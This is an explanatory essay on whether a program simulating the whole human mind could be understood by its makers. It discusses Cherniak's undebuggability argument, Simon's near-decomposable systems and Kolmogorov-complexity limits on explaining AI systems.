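# Can the makers of a program that simulates the human mind understand it?

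## The question and the argument

If engineers made a computer program that simulated the human mind, could they understand it? Such a program (a *mind's program*, for short) would reproduce all of a human being's cognition, rather than a single skill such as playing chess. A number of philosophers and computer scientists have argued that the program would be so large and irregular that any adequate description of it would be too long for a person to grasp, and that its makers would understand it no better than anyone else. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave the fullest version of the argument in 1988, though parts of it date from the first years of electronic computing.

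The puzzle already arises with much smaller programs. Someone can have every instruction in a program, run it as often as they like, and still be unable to say why it does what it does. Charles Bonini, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had this problem with his simulation of an imaginary business firm that decided how much to produce and what prices to charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* defines a simulation, in the narrowest sense, as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. Bonini could generate many years of the firm's decisions in a short time, then change its decision procedures or its environment and run the program again. His fellow student William Starbuck (2004), in *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World*, quotes Bonini's dissertation: "We cannot explain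 completely the reasons why the firm behaves in a specific fashion."

Starbuck, who later spent six years with John Dutton trying to simulate the work of a factory scheduler, named this problem Bonini's paradox. He and Dutton wrote that a model becomes harder to understand as it gets more realistic, until it is as hard to understand as the thing it represents. A programmer can add instructions that record every calculation, but the record then has so many small steps that it must itself be analyzed. The paradox is probably too strong as a general law. Bonini wrote only that he could not explain his program *completely*, and it was easier to study than a real company in at least one respect, because he could change one rule and rerun the same years.

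### What understanding a program could mean

The word "understanding" covers at least four achievements here, and a person may have some of them without the rest.

The makers of a program could have its full listing and still not understand it. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. Suppose a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a mountain of computer tape, but would still have to work out where in it to look for turbulence or temperature, because even a complete record of the molecules would not supply those concepts.

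Anyone with a program's code can predict what it will do by running it. The mathematician Alan Turing noted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that, given the full table of a machine's states and the rules for moving between them, one can calculate its future behaviour, and a second computer can do the calculating. The magazine The New Atlantis observed in a post on brain simulation that someone who looks at the instructions a processor executes can predict a program's behaviour completely without necessarily grasping its higher-level structure. Predicting how the program will behave in cases nobody has tried, without a full run, takes more than the ability to repeat its steps.

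Explaining how the parts produce the outputs is a further task. Starbuck cites several studies which found that people reading a program must reason forward from an assumption to its consequences, and backward from a piece of behaviour to the assumptions responsible for it. Bonini's computer worked out the consequences of his assumptions, but he was stuck on tracing the program's behaviour back to them.

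Verifying that a program is right is different from understanding it. An accountant can check a payroll program's results against the rules of pay. For a program that simulates the mind, the standard would presumably be a human being. Turing's imitation game is roughly this sort of test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the machine did well, it would have given the right kind of answers, but its makers might know no more than before about why it gave them. A programmer may also be able to explain how a faulty program works.

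In the argument about minds, understanding a program means being able to explain from its parts why it behaves as it does and to predict how it will behave in untried cases. Neither having its source code nor seeing it pass a test is enough.

### The premises

The argument has three premises.

1. A mind's program must contain a very large amount of information (the *size premise*).
2. Nobody can reduce this information to a *compact description*, that is, a description much shorter than the program itself from which the program's behaviour follows (the *compression premise*).
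3. People can understand a program only through a compact description (the *comprehension premise*).

If all three hold, no person can understand a mind's program, and that includes the people who made it.

Size alone would not be enough for the argument, because large things often have short descriptions. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have nearly 10^20 entries, but the multiplication method children learn at school can replace it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the compression premise.

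In Turing's day, estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favored the low end and said he would be surprised if playing the imitation game well took more than 10^9, half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The game requires holding a typed conversation, which is only part of human cognition. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away.

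Those sixty might understand the result between them even if no one of them could alone. Humphreys points out that scientists already divide up long procedures and proofs so that no single person understands the whole. Whether that would help with a mind's program depends on how cleanly the program divides into parts. Sixty specialists could each explain a section and still be unable to say how the sections affect one another, and Starbuck attributes the difficulty of models like Bonini's to such obscure connections between subroutines. The comprehension premise seems more secure the harder it is to study a program's parts one at a time.

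Someone can accept all three premises and still believe that a mind's program could exist and that people could build one. When Turing defined what counted as a machine for his game, he wanted to allow for engineers who build a working machine by largely experimental methods and cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates. The mathematician John von Neumann had been more doubtful about building without theory. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of September 1948, he said that without a very advanced theory of automata and information, it was unlikely that anyone could build automata much more complex than those of his time, and inconceivable that anyone could build one as complex as the human nervous system. An *emulation*, which copies a brain's components and connections instead of modelling its functions, might not need such a theory. The New Atlantis warned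 that even a completely accurate model of the brain would not necessarily lead to an understanding of the mind, since a low-level simulation is as hard to understand as the original.

### Three ways the conclusion could be true

A mind's program may have no compact description, it may have one that nobody can find with feasible effort, or somebody may find one that no person can grasp. These possibilities call for different evidence. A proof that no compact description exists would be conclusive, but after a failed search, a better method might still find one.

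Von Neumann's lecture gives an early argument that no compact description exists. He used the example of triangles, which people recognise whether the sides are straight, curved, partly drawn or only suggested by shading. Each case is easy to describe in words, but a catalogue of them all would be very long and vague at its boundaries. Triangles are also a minute part of what he called visual analogy, the general capacity to see one figure as being of the same kind as another. He saw no basis for saying whether a full definition would take thousands of volumes, millions, or more than anyone could use. He suggested that the simplest way to say what visual analogy is might be to set out the connections of the visual brain, so that the object would be its own simplest description. He was tentative about this, citing "some results in modern logic" without working them through for brains, and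 he still believed that a new, essentially logical theory of complicated automata was needed.

Mathematicians later found an exact measure for this idea. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it, or, for a function, the shortest program that computes it. A string of a million zeros has a very low Kolmogorov complexity because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a high one, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use, so a program that prints it must contain more or less the whole record. A mind's program would be close to its own simplest description if its length were close to the Kolmogorov complexity of the function it computes.

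In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) uses this idea in a related argument about AI systems more intelligent than people. He treats explaining a decision as a form of lossless compression. Because no method can shorten some strings, he infers that some decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. This inference is hasty, because the existence of such strings doesn't show whether a given mind's program is among them. Full accuracy is also a strict standard, since an account that got most of a mind's behaviour right would fail it but still give us a great deal of understanding.

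A compact description might instead exist but be impossible to find. Turing had a small program running on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to an untried number, and he considered a thousand years a reasonable time for such an inquiry. A short description existed, because Turing had written the program, but his challengers would see only its outputs. The makers of a mind's program would have the listing. The example therefore shows how badly observation from outside can fail, but leaves open how hard it is to get from a long listing to a short one.

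The remaining possibility is that the program has a short description that nobody can understand. Yampolskiy argues that people could not completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions by a superintelligent system, and compares adults to a small child who asks where babies come from. The comparison relies on a gap in ability, so it applies poorly to a mind's program, which would only reproduce human cognition. He also quotes a more applicable remark from José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, that Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information something contains, not how hard it is to understand. A page of dense symbols may be incomprehensible to every reader. If a mind's program had a description like that, the compression premise would be false but the conclusion would still be true. A defender of the argument would then have to say more about what people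 can comprehend than that they need short descriptions.

### Opacity and trained networks

Humphreys's term for Bonini's condition is epistemic opacity. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. Which elements are relevant depends on the process and the person; one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds trivial. Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and complex for any individual or group to reproduce or follow in practice.

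This is weaker than the conclusion about minds. A program that adds up a billion numbers takes more steps than a person could check in a lifetime, but anyone who knows how addition works can explain the whole run. Similarly, Humphreys writes that the opacity between a model and its application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now solve only by brute calculation. A compact description can therefore remove opacity, so someone who shows that the steps of a mind's program are essentially opaque must still argue for the compression premise.

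The problem takes a particular form in programs whose contents nobody writes line by line. A *neural network* is a program made of many simple connected units. The idea comes from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Each of their formal neurons, which von Neumann described in his lecture, sends out a pulse if enough exciting signals reach it at once and no inhibiting signal does. The units of a present-day network work with graded numbers instead of pulses. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule to the sum and passes the answer on to other units. The weights and some similar numbers are the network's *parameters*.

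*Training* sets the values of the parameters. Engineers usually start with random values, feed in an example and measure how far the output is from the one they want. A training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process is repeated over a very large number of examples. The engineers designed the network's layout and the training procedure, and they can explain both. But they did not choose the parameters' values, and the only reason they can give for any particular value is that training produced it.

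Yampolskiy illustrates the consequence with a network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that reported all hundred, with every weight, would be exact but of little use. One that named only the two most important facts would be readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision. These explanations are extremes, and there may be useful ones between them. For example, somebody might find that forty of the facts affect the decision only through the applicant's income. An explanation in terms of income would then be simpler than the full network without misrepresenting it. People have to examine a given network to find out whether such intermediate explanations exist for it.

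Turing wanted a quicker method than having sixty programmers work for fifty years, so he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. The teacher, he wrote, would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine, but could still predict to some extent how it would behave. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He used the teacher's ignorance to argue against the view, which he took from Ada Lovelace's account of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

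## Cherniak's estimate of the size of the mind's program

Turing's figure of 10^9 binary digits was a guess about a machine that could hold a typed conversation, whereas Christopher Cherniak tried to count what a whole mind contains. His *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (*Communications of the ACM*, April 1988) argues that a program for all of human mentality would be so large and so messily connected that people could neither show it was correct nor fully understand it.

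Cherniak began by complaining that researchers tend to work out a model of the mind on very small cases and then assume that it will work for a whole person. For example, many philosophical theories of rationality describe an agent who can always tell whether a sentence follows from a set of premises in first-order logic. Alonzo Church had proved half a century earlier that no algorithm can do this, but Cherniak could find nobody who had asked whether the ideal agent was supposed to outdo every algorithm. He asked a more practical question about the view that the mind is a program. Since a program is a text, he wanted to know how long this one is.

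### The inventory

Cherniak treated the mind as a store of representations and rules, the conventional view in cognitive science at the time, and counted the entries in that store.

| Part of the mind | Items | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 100,000 | 50,000 words, as in an abridged college dictionary, and as many concepts |
| Encyclopedia | 100,000 | General facts and common sense; same size as the dictionary |
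| Goals | 100,000 | Same size as the encyclopedia |
| Memories of events | 2,000,000 | One new memory a minute, with most of them lost |
| Visual patterns | 200,000 | Written characters, chess positions, faces, places |
| Patterns for the other senses | 200,000 | Same size as vision |
| Motor skills | 200,000 | Same size as vision |

The sum is 2.9 million, which Cherniak rounded to 3 million. He treated this estimate as uncertain by a factor of several and worked with a range of 1 to 10 million.

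More than two-thirds of the total consists of memories of events. A life of seventy years lasts about 36 million minutes. Cherniak took off a third for dreamless sleep, which leaves 24 million, and supposed that people forget nine-tenths of the rest, which leaves 2.4 million. To support such a large figure, he cited experiments with pictures. Haber's subjects saw over 2,500 pictures, one every ten seconds, and recognised them almost perfectly an hour later. Some of Standing's subjects looked at 10,000 pictures and recognised them with 60 percent accuracy days later. These experiments suggest that human memory can hold a lot, but recognising pictures is weak evidence that people store one lasting memory for every ten waking minutes of an ordinary life.

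The visual figure is also partly a guess. A very well-read person can learn 50,000 Chinese characters, and chess experts seem to know about 30,000 patterns of pieces, which makes 80,000 items. The other 120,000 are an allowance for faces, streets and everything else people recognise by sight.

Cherniak thought that his estimate agreed fairly well with similar estimates by other people. Marvin Minsky had said that a million "elements of knowledge" would be enough for a machine of very great intelligence. The psychologist John Anderson estimated that an adult has between tens of thousands and tens of millions of rules in memory for procedures, as well as a large store of facts. The agreement is loose, since the top of Anderson's range is about a thousand times the bottom.

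### Room in the cortex

Cherniak then asked whether a human head could hold this much. He used the top of his range, 10 million items, and the figures for the cerebral cortex that anatomists accepted in 1988: 10 billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, or 5 × 10^13 synapses in total. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron affects another, and most researchers took synapses to be the site of memory. If a fifth of them store the inventory, there are a million synapses for each item. At one bit per synapse, an item can take up a million bits, or about 60 typed pages.

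The estimate would have failed this check if there had been fewer than 24 synapses per item, because it takes 24 bits to give each of 10 million items its own label. The check is very lenient. The same 10^13 synapses could label about 260 billion items, so an inventory 26,000 times as long would also have passed. The check does rule out a cortex that stores the text of all 80 million volumes in the Library of Congress at one bit per synapse. But it only limits how much a mind can contain and is no evidence of how much a mind does contain. Cherniak claimed only that his figure was "not entirely unrealistic", which seems fair.

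### A billion statements

To estimate the program's length, Cherniak supposed that each of the 10 million elements would be 100 statements long, so the mind's program would have a billion statements. A person who read one statement every second, without sleeping, would need nearly 32 years to read them all.

Cherniak compared his estimate with the size of the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the shield against ballistic missiles that the United States was planning in the 1980s. Estimates for the original design ran up to 10 million lines of code, a hundredth of his figure for the mind. The computer scientist David Parnas had resigned from an advisory panel on the project in 1985 because he believed that nobody would be able to trust the software. Cherniak thought that a mind's program posed basically the same problem of verification, but with lower stakes, because a failed model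 of the mind would only embarrass its researchers. They could also test their model without a nuclear war, which a full test of the missile shield would have required.

He also cited studies which found that software contains about one bug per 100 statements even after proper testing. Corrections tend to contain more errors than the original code, and the rate of bugs often rises as programs grow. At one bug per 100 statements, a program of a billion statements would have 10 million bugs. Both figures are Cherniak's, but he did not make this calculation himself.

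There are reasons to distrust the result. The rate comes from software that people wrote, and a mind's program might come about in some other way. Most items in the inventory are memories, and a false detail in the memory of a breakfast probably does less damage than a wrong instruction in a procedure. Cherniak deliberately ignored the difference between procedures and data because he considered both about equally hard to debug, but this is doubtful for isolated memories.

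It's also unclear what would count as a bug in a model of the human mind. Programmers ordinarily check a program against a specification of its task. A model of the mind has to make the mistakes that people make, so a lapse of logic may be correct output. A bug would be any difference between the model and a human being, but nobody has a specification of a human being to check the model against.

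### Four obstacles to verification

Cherniak used "verification" to mean showing that, for the appropriate inputs, a program is correct (it gives only right outputs), complete (it always gives an output) and tractable (it uses an acceptable amount of computing resources). He argued that four properties of a mind's program would hinder verification: it would be huge, "branchy" and holistic, quick-and-dirty, and a *kludge*, a working system made of many ad hoc parts with no general principle behind them.

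Proving such a large program correct would be impractical. Some computer scientists, following Edsger Dijkstra, wanted programmers to prove mathematically that their programs were correct. Parnas had seen such proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines. A proof for a billion statements would be enormous, and people would make mistakes in it, so it would add little confidence. Cherniak pointed out that David Gries's textbook on the method, in which Gries wrote that finding an error should be the exception, contains a misprint by the second page of the preface.

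Branching makes it hard to test a program piece by piece. A manufacturer can test a computer disk by sampling patches of its surface, because the patches fail more or less independently. But the number of possible sequences of a program's states grows explosively with its size, and some faults appear only in particular combinations of states.

Cherniak illustrated this growth with the task of checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent. The simplest method is a truth table, which lists every way in which the independent propositions in the beliefs could be true or false. The beliefs are consistent if they are all true on at least one line. With n propositions the table has 2^n lines. Cherniak imagined an ideal computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton. A proton is about 10^-13 centimetres across, so the computer checks about 3 × 10^23 lines a second. He took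 the universe to be 20 billion years old, or 6.3 × 10^17 seconds, in which time the computer would check about 1.9 × 10^41 lines. That is just enough time to finish a table for 137 propositions, which has 1.7 × 10^41 lines, but not one for 138, which has 3.5 × 10^41. The age of the universe hardly matters, since halving it lowers the limit by only one proposition.

This figure is for one crude method, however. Suppose that the 138 propositions fall into thirteen groups of ten and one group of eight, and that no belief mentions propositions from two groups. The computer can then check each group separately, using only 13,568 lines in total. The task becomes hopeless when there are many propositions and the beliefs connect them all.

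Cherniak adopted the holism of the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, who had long held that a person's beliefs form a connected web, so that a change in one place may require changes anywhere else. He reasoned that if revisions can spread through the web, so can defects. Programmers normally contain errors by dividing a program into self-contained modules, but holism limits how far they can divide a model of cognition.

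Cherniak weakened this point a few lines later. Real people do not draw all the consequences of their beliefs, and they keep some beliefs in separate compartments. In classical logic a contradiction implies every proposition, yet a person with contradictory beliefs does not end up believing everything. Cherniak observed that such departures from ideal rationality quarantine bugs. They might also help anyone studying the program, because a barrier that stops an error from spreading lets an investigator ignore what is on the other side, at least for a while.

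The mind's program would be quick-and-dirty because, as the truth table suggests, exact reasoning takes too much computation. People have to rely on faster procedures that sometimes give a wrong answer or none. Success is easy to define for an exact procedure. To test a shortcut, someone has to decide whether it fails rarely enough in the cases that matter, and must therefore know which cases come up and how often. Richard Karp, a leading researcher on this sort of analysis, called the choice of probabilities a fundamental problem even for well-defined mathematical tasks. In everyday life the important cases depend on a person's goals and circumstances, and Cherniak doubted that anyone could specify them clearly. People might be able to say only that the program has worked so far. He thought this was already a handicap in practice. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, had been outperforming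 physicians for over a decade, but an official at the National Library of Medicine knew of only a handful of medical expert systems in regular clinical use, and MYCIN was not one of them.

A kludge need not be quick-and-dirty, because a program's elegance does not determine whether it is correct. Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor had urged that a proper theory of cognition should consist of a few powerful general principles, as classical mechanics does. Cherniak agreed that if the mind were like that, its software would be relatively easy to verify. He thought the mind was more likely to be a patchwork of special-purpose procedures, but described the question as a matter of "current empirical investigation" and "some controversy".

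The argument about understanding depends most on the claim that the mind is a kludge, because a very long program built on a few principles would have a compact description. Cherniak gave two reasons for doubting that mental structure can be compressed much. First, it is easy to imagine a short genetic code for the orderly map from the retina to the visual cortex, but hard to imagine one for a set of concepts that includes "telephone" and "bachelor". Second, people's beliefs vary so much that they look more like geography than geometry. The first reason shows that the brain's regularities may not help in describing concepts, but concepts could have regularities of their own. The second is better, but it applies to what people happen to know and is much weaker for the abilities that nearly everyone shares.

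Fodor also doubted that programs were a good way to understand the mind. Christopher Green quotes him as saying that the "whole enterprise" of old-fashioned AI was in a sense ill-founded because its methodology was bad, though its picture of the mind was not wrong. So someone can believe that the mind is a computation and still expect to learn little about it from building a program.

### Cherniak's concessions

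Cherniak allowed that a program for the mind could exist. Evolution may already have produced one, and he imagined Martians handing over another. But people would be unable to establish that it was the right program. He attributed this to the structure of the mind. Joseph Weizenbaum had also described incomprehensible programs, but Cherniak attributed those to careless programming.

Cherniak also allowed that people could in principle understand the program completely, just as an engineer could in principle design a bridge using quantum mechanics, but he found this "cold comfort". In practice, he expected people to be able to grasp some of the program's overall plan and any part that was small and cleanly separable. He thought very large programs were unmanageable only if they had the awkward structure of a human mind. He left open whether a simpler program, organised quite differently from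 a person, could produce the full range of intelligent human behaviour. If it could, his argument would not apply to engineers who wanted those abilities but did not need to simulate a human mind.

In a more recent book, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answers that they have shown only that it is impossible in practice, given current mathematical techniques. This reply would not refute Cherniak, whose conclusion was only about what is practical. But his conclusion also depends on current techniques. He thought better methods of proof would not help, mainly because people cannot trust very long proofs. A small, reliable program that checked the proofs would weaken that reason, though people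 might then know that a mind's program was correct without understanding it any better.

### If the count is wrong

The size of the inventory depends heavily on its assumptions. If people forget 99 percent of their waking minutes instead of 90 percent, they keep about 240,000 memories and the total falls to 1.1 million items. If they forget nothing, it rises to about 25 million. The length of each item affects the program's size even more, and Cherniak gave no real support for his figure of 100 statements per item. A програm with a million items of 10 statements each would have 10 million statements. One with ten million items of 60 pages each, at 50 statements to the page, would have about 30 billion. The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of at least 3,000.

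Most of this does not undermine Cherniak's conclusion about verification. Even the smallest of these programs would be as long as the missile-defence software that Parnas considered untrustworthy. If Parnas was right, the mind's program would be untrustworthy even if the count were a hundred times lower.

The number of items is probably the wrong measure of whether people can understand the program, because it ignores how much of the list follows from the rest. Drew McDermott (2013) discusses an imaginary program, the Humongous Table Program, that holds a conversation by looking up what to say next in a table of every possible exchange. The table would be far larger than Cherniak's inventory, yet one sentence explains how the program works. That sentence would not help anyone predict the program's replies. But McDermott points out that the table could be an "optimized" version of a computational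 model of a mind. The model might then be a much shorter description of the table than the table itself, and the number of entries would be misleading.

The two million memories may also not belong in the program. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon treated memory as part of the surroundings in which thinking takes place, and a chapter of his *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996) is subtitled "Memory as Environment for Thought". On this view, 900,000 items remain, and an explanation of how a person remembers need not list everything that the person remembers. But predicting how a particular person will react to the name of an old friend would require knowing about the friend.

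### Verification and understanding

Most of Cherniak's argument concerns verification, but he concludes that people could not "deal with or fully understand" the mind's program. This is a bigger step than he makes it look, because people can understand a program they cannot certify, as one of his own examples shows. William Kahan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had argued that no calculator in the foreseeable future would be free of serious rounding errors. Kahan favoured treating such errors as limits of the design, and predicting and managing the important kinds. An engineer who can do that understands the calculator rather well.

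Understanding requires both explanation and prediction, and undiscovered bugs threaten prediction. If there are ten million of them, anyone's forecasts will fail somewhere, though how often depends on how often people run into the bugs. Bugs do less harm to explanation, because when one appears, a programmer may be able to trace it and say exactly what went wrong. A program whose parts all affect one another would prevent this, so Cherniak's case against understanding depends mainly on holism and the kludge.

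Cherniak saw signs that the problem had already begun. In a footnote he mentioned a science-fiction story in which he had made fun of AI engineering for advancing faster than theory, so that its practical successes increased as understanding of how the software worked declined. He expected neural networks, which were then coming back into fashion, to be even harder to evaluate.

### Simon's watchmakers

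Twenty-six years earlier, Simon had given a reason to expect the opposite of holism. He taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Bonini wrote his simulation of a firm. *Embodied Functionalism and Inner Complexity* (2016) credits Simon's work with preparing the way for both the modular view of the mind and Cherniak's earlier research on the limits of human rationality.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have a thousand parts each. When Tempus stops to answer the telephone, his unfinished watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units, so he loses only a few minutes' work when he is interrupted. If they have a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted each time they add a part,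 Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster when they can pass through stable intermediate forms. Since evolution has had limited time, the complex systems in nature should mostly consist of parts within parts.

Systems like this are often what he called *nearly decomposable*. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles in each room. The temperatures differ everywhere at first. After a few hours the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, and after several days the whole building does. If the rates of heat flow between cubicles are written as a matrix, with each room's cubicles next to one another, the large numbers all lie in square blocks along the diagonal, and the numbers outside the blocks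 are zero or very small. In such a system each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature.

Near-decomposability would make a mind's program much easier to study. Ten million items have about 5 × 10^13 pairs that might interact. If the items fall into a thousand modules of 10,000 each, there are about 5 × 10^10 pairs inside the modules, a thousandfold reduction, plus half a million pairs of modules to consider in outline. Nobody could read all of the billion statements even then, but specialists could divide the work, and each could explain a section without knowing the details of the others.

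An argument about evolution may not extend to knowledge, which people acquire in a single lifetime, but Simon thought that something similar held for problem solving, where a recognisable partial result plays the role of Hora's stable units. He compared it to opening a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. Someone who tries combinations blindly would need fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only about five hundred if each dial clicks at its correct setting. People who learn in this way might well end up with knowledge in separable pieces.

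Simon admitted exceptions, though. An economy is nearly decomposable in most respects, because the price of a commodity depends mainly on the prices of a few others. But consumers buy from almost every industry, so their spending is strongly linked to most of the economy. General beliefs about the world may be linked to most of the mind in a similar way. Vision and the control of movement could be fairly separate modules and still both add to and draw on a body of common knowledge with no clear internal boundaries. Simon also remarked that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong interactions over long distances, so distant parts of a brain are not necessarily independent.

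Simon wrote that if there are important complex systems that are not hierarchic, they may largely escape our understanding, because analysing them would exceed our capacities of memory and computation. He and Cherniak therefore agree about what follows if the mind is holistic, but they differ over how holistic it is, and neither measured it. Psychologists have argued about whether the successes so far extend to the difficult part of explaining the mind. In *Two Projects for Understanding the Mind*, Chater and Pickering dispute a claim that researchers have already explained, in computational terms, processes that draw on a great deal of knowledge, such as problem solving.

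### The brain's blueprint

Cherniak closed by comparing the mind's program with the genetic information for building a brain, and estimated that the program would be far longer. He found this ironic, because people usually suppose that a description of the mind as a program would be simpler than a description of the brain, with its billions of neurons. The human genome has only about three billion base units. After allowing for repeated and non-coding stretches and other inefficiencies, he estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 typed pages of genetic text were available for the brain. A billion program statements at 50 to the page would fill 20 million pages, roughly 700 to 2,000 times as many. He added that the genetic text was also orders of magnitude shorter than the missile-defence software. That seems to overstate the difference, since the software's 10 million lines would fill about 200,000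 pages, or 7 to 20 times the length of the genetic text.

Cherniak concluded that if the software description is as unmanageable as the neural one, cognitive scientists lose little by going back to studying the brain. He did so himself, and later reported that the eleven main clusters of neurons in a small roundworm are arranged in the order that requires the least total length of connecting fibre, out of about 40 million possible orders. This finding describes one feature of a nervous system very compactly, but it leaves out what the neurons do.

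The comparison with the genome is less paradoxical than it looks. Genes contain instructions for growing a brain, while Cherniak's inventory lists the contents of an adult mind, including a vocabulary and two million memories that no embryo has. Instructions can be much shorter than a description of the result, particularly when most of the content comes from outside, and a person acquires nearly everything in the inventory during life.

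## How short a description of a mind could be

Cherniak doubted that anyone could compress the mind's program much, but he had no way to measure how much compression was possible. Kolmogorov complexity makes the compression premise exact. Mathematicians have proved much about this measure, but most of their results concern strings and functions in general, while the premise is about one particular program.

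### Counting programs

Let U be a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Write U(p) for the output when U runs the program p, and |p| for the length of p in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every input x. The choice of computer makes little difference for large objects. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing computers changes K by at most that length.

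Counting shows that most strings are incompressible. There are 2^n strings of n bits. The number of programs shorter than n − c bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1, and each program prints at most one string. So less than a fraction 2^−c of the strings can be printed by a program more than c bits shorter than the string. With c = 20, fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, however long the strings are.

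Like Yampolskiy's inference about decisions, this count leaves open whether a mind's program is one of the incompressible strings. It applies to strings chosen at random, and nobody would get a mind's program that way. Only a tiny minority of strings of that length would do anything sensible if a computer ran them, and those could be far more compressible than the rest. English prose, for example, is a tiny minority of all strings of letters, and ordinary software can shorten it by more than half.

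Nor can anyone settle the matter with a general method for calculating K. Suppose a program C could calculate the complexity of every string. Somebody could then add a few lines to C to make a search program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is over a billion bits. If the search program were shorter than a billion bits, it would print a string that no program of its length can print, so C cannot exist. If it were longer, the same argument would work with a higher threshold.

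Upper bounds on K are easier to find, because any shorter program that does the same job provides one. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that lower bounds are much harder. Every consistent set of axioms has a limit, in bits, and nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds it. A mind's program would presumably be well past that limit for the axioms mathematicians normally use. If so, mathematicians cannot give a purely mathematical proof from those axioms that the program has no compact description, even if it has none.

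How complex something looks is also a poor guide to how short its description could be. In 2015 Rajveer Meena set a record by memorising 70,000 digits of pi. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) use this record to estimate that a person can memorise at most 233,000 bits of material without obvious regularities. Yet a few lines of code can print the same digits, which someone who saw only the digits might never guess.

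### Explanations simpler than the model

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies Kolmogorov complexity to explanations of AI systems. Rao treats a system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to understand. Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant that depends only on the universal computer, then f and g differ on at least one input.

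The proof is that if f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function and have the same shortest program. The proof doesn't need the constant. The theorem is therefore almost a restatement of the definition, and it doesn't support the compression premise. K(f) depends on the function, not on the program someone has written for it. If a program of a billion statements had an exact equivalent of ten pages, K(f) would be at most ten pages, and the theorem would allow a ten-page explanation.

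Rao also claims, wrongly, that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero even if the average covers only the inputs that occur in practice. Suppose that f follows a simple rule on every input that occurs and a long random table on the inputs that never do. K(f) is then large, but the simple rule has an average error of zero. Rao argues that a short program for the inputs that occur, together with corrections for the others, would be shorter than the shortest description of f, but the corrections can be as long as everything the short program saved. His proof works if every input has some chance of occurring, but then a single mistake on a very rare input is enough to raise the average error above zero.

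His theorem about random functions is also too strong. He considers a function that assigns yes or no by coin toss to each of the 2^n possible inputs of n bits. He claims that any explanation shorter than the full table by a little more than n bits will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation that copied 60 percent of the table and answered "yes" to everything else would be right about 80 percent of the time. Rao's calculation supports the claim only for explanations shorter than about 18 percent of the table. So even a function with no pattern has partial descriptions that are much better than guessing.

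The prospects are better for functions that vary smoothly. Suppose that changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most L times that amount. The function can then be approximated by dividing the space of inputs into small boxes and giving one output for each. With d input variables and a tolerated error of δ, this takes roughly (L/δ)^d boxes. That is impractical for a thousand variables, but real inputs rarely fill the whole space. Rao shows that if the thousand variables always stay close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10. When L/δ is 10, this cuts the number of boxes from about 10^1000 to about 10^10. Nobody could read ten billion boxes either, but these figures are only upper limits. A function with more structure than smoothness could have a much shorter approximate description.

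Rao argues that a local explanation, which covers only inputs near a given one, needs only about log(Lr/δ) bits, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. He proves this only for neighbourhoods so small that a single output is accurate enough throughout. For larger ones, he proposes a program that finds which small region an input is in and returns the value for that region, but he doesn't count the bits needed to store the values. With a hundred variables, doubling the radius can multiply the number of regions by 2^100.

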